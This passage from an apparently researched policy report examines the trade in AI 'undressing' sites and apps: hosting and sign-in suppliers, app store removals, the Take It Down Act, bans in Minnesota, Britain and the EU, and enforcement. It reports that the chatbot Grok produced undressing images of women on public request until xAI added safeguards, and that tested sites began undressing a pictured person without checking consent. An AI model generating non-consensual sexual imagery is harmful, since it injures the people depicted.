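The most complete closure came when a supplier withdrew. On 6 May 2025 MrDeepFakes, a site with more than 650,000 users who shared fake sexual videos, shut down for good. In its closing notice, quoted in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, the site blamed the permanent withdrawal of a "critical service provider" and a loss of data that made it impossible to continue.

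The difficulty of replacing what a site loses explains the result. A new host is cheap, but MrDeepFakes could not replace years of videos, discussions and customer relationships. An undressing site has much less to lose, because customers supply their own photographs and want a picture within minutes. The institute warns that the standard software these sites use lets operators move quickly to a new host.

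Sign-in services are even easier to replace. In August 2024, after *Wired* asked about undressing sites that let customers log in with their existing accounts, Apple and Discord said they had removed the developer accounts involved. The sites could still register customers by email, and many offered Google's sign-in service. In late 2025, customers could log in with Google at six of the ten leading sites that Indicator tracked.

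No large supplier seems to have cut off all the undressing sites at once. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their delivery, served 58 per cent of the institute's 181 sites, and the registrar Namecheap had registered 36 per cent of the domains. The institute does not suggest that either company knew what its customers were selling, although Indicator had published its figures on Amazon, Cloudflare and Google the year before. A joint withdrawal would interrupt far more sites than any lawsuit has. Suppliers could also cut off all of an operator's sites together, because the 28 sites the institute studied led it to at least 12 groups of domains with signs of common ownership.

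Apple and Google have gone further in their app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress a person in a photograph. The apps had earned $117 million, though many presumably had other uses too. Both companies deleted most of them, but the group could still easily find such apps in March. In June the same searches found none. Apple has also added a rule against hiding harmful features during its review, according to *Deepfake Protection* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition. General photo editors that can do the same thing are harder to find by searching for words like "undress", and anyone with a phone can still use the websites.

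### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC can treat a failure to do so as a violation of one of its rules, so it can seek penalties without the obstacle that the *AMG Capital* ruling created in many health cases.

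The Act targets the publication of the images, so it gives an operator who only sells them to customers little reason to close, move or change its payment methods. It could reduce demand among customers who want an audience, and the institute found many of those. But the duty to remove an image starts with a request, so the victim has to find the image first. A picture passed round a school by private message may never reach a public platform. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, make a similar objection to European rules that rely on victims' reports. They want payment companies, hosts, domain registrars and app stores to have duties as well.

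### Bans on the apps

Some governments have now banned the tools themselves. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, doubted this was necessary. It concluded that existing law already gave prosecutors enough grounds to act, which would mean the main problem is a lack of enforcement.

Minnesota passed the first US ban on AI undressing apps, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Nudification’ apps have states ‘scrambling’ to hold big tech accountable* (2026). The law lets victims sue providers, and a court refused a request to block it from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, according to Sunil's *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps* (August 2026). Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to supply the tools.

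The European Union's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers may not offer a system that can make such images unless it has adequate safeguards, such as a way to detect abuse, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €35 million is about what Indicator estimated the whole trade earned in a year.

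On the first morning of the ban, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most visited sites in Germany and Italy. Most seemed to rely on asking users to confirm that they had consent. He tested ten sites with a realistic AI-made picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected the picture for its content, and eight began to undress the person without payment. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but the operators had known since May that it was coming and had not left the market.

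The operators will be hard to fine. The institute identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, and none was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership records. One busy site had registrations in England and Belize, terms governed by Estonian law, and separate companies to collect the money and provide the service. The free-trial sellers used shell companies in much the same way. The European Commission may have more success with larger companies. On the day the ban began, it asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). In Taiwan, the threat of a fine for each advert was enough to change Meta's behaviour.

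### What the health cases would have predicted

The undressing trade has displacement, shell companies and a wide choice of hosts, as the health cases would lead one to expect. Those cases also suggest that payment is the weak point, and Gibson and colleagues recommend targeting it for that reason, citing earlier research on spam and the banks spammers used. So far, pressure on payments has worked on Civitai, which had other business to protect, but much less on the undressing sites.

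Two signals that helped the card networks are weaker here. Satisfied customers don't dispute charges, so chargebacks reveal little. Test purchases are harder because a victim usually doesn't know which site made the image, and an investigator can't ethically upload a stranger's photograph to find out. Mantzarlis avoided the ethical problem by testing with a picture of a person who does not exist, so his test could not show what a site would do with a real face. He suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites handle uploaded pictures or legally protect tests that use real photographs people have donated.

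Gatekeepers can identify abusive undressing sites more easily than dishonest supplement sellers. A payment company can't tell from a bottle of turmeric whether its seller is honest, but most undressing sites advertise the abuse on their front page. Only consent could make the service acceptable, and no site in Gibson's sample verified it. A gatekeeper that dropped every such site would make few mistakes, so difficult judgements explain less of the slow response by hosts and advertising platforms than they do in health.

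Customers can also make the images themselves, whereas buyers of false cures rely on a seller. The institute found forum users who followed guides to do this on their own computers with open-weight models, where no payment company or host can stop them. This takes more skill than uploading a photograph, so closing the sites would still stop many of their customers.

A company can do more when it alone controls the model. People on X had been publicly asking Grok to undress women in photographs. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image editing to paying users, and five days later it added safeguards against undressing. The institute counted more than 428,000 requests to alter women's clothing or appearance from November to the end of March, of which about 33,000 came in February and 15,000 in March. Requests would have fallen somewhat anyway as publicity faded, but Grok appeared to have stopped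 producing the images even though people were still asking for them.
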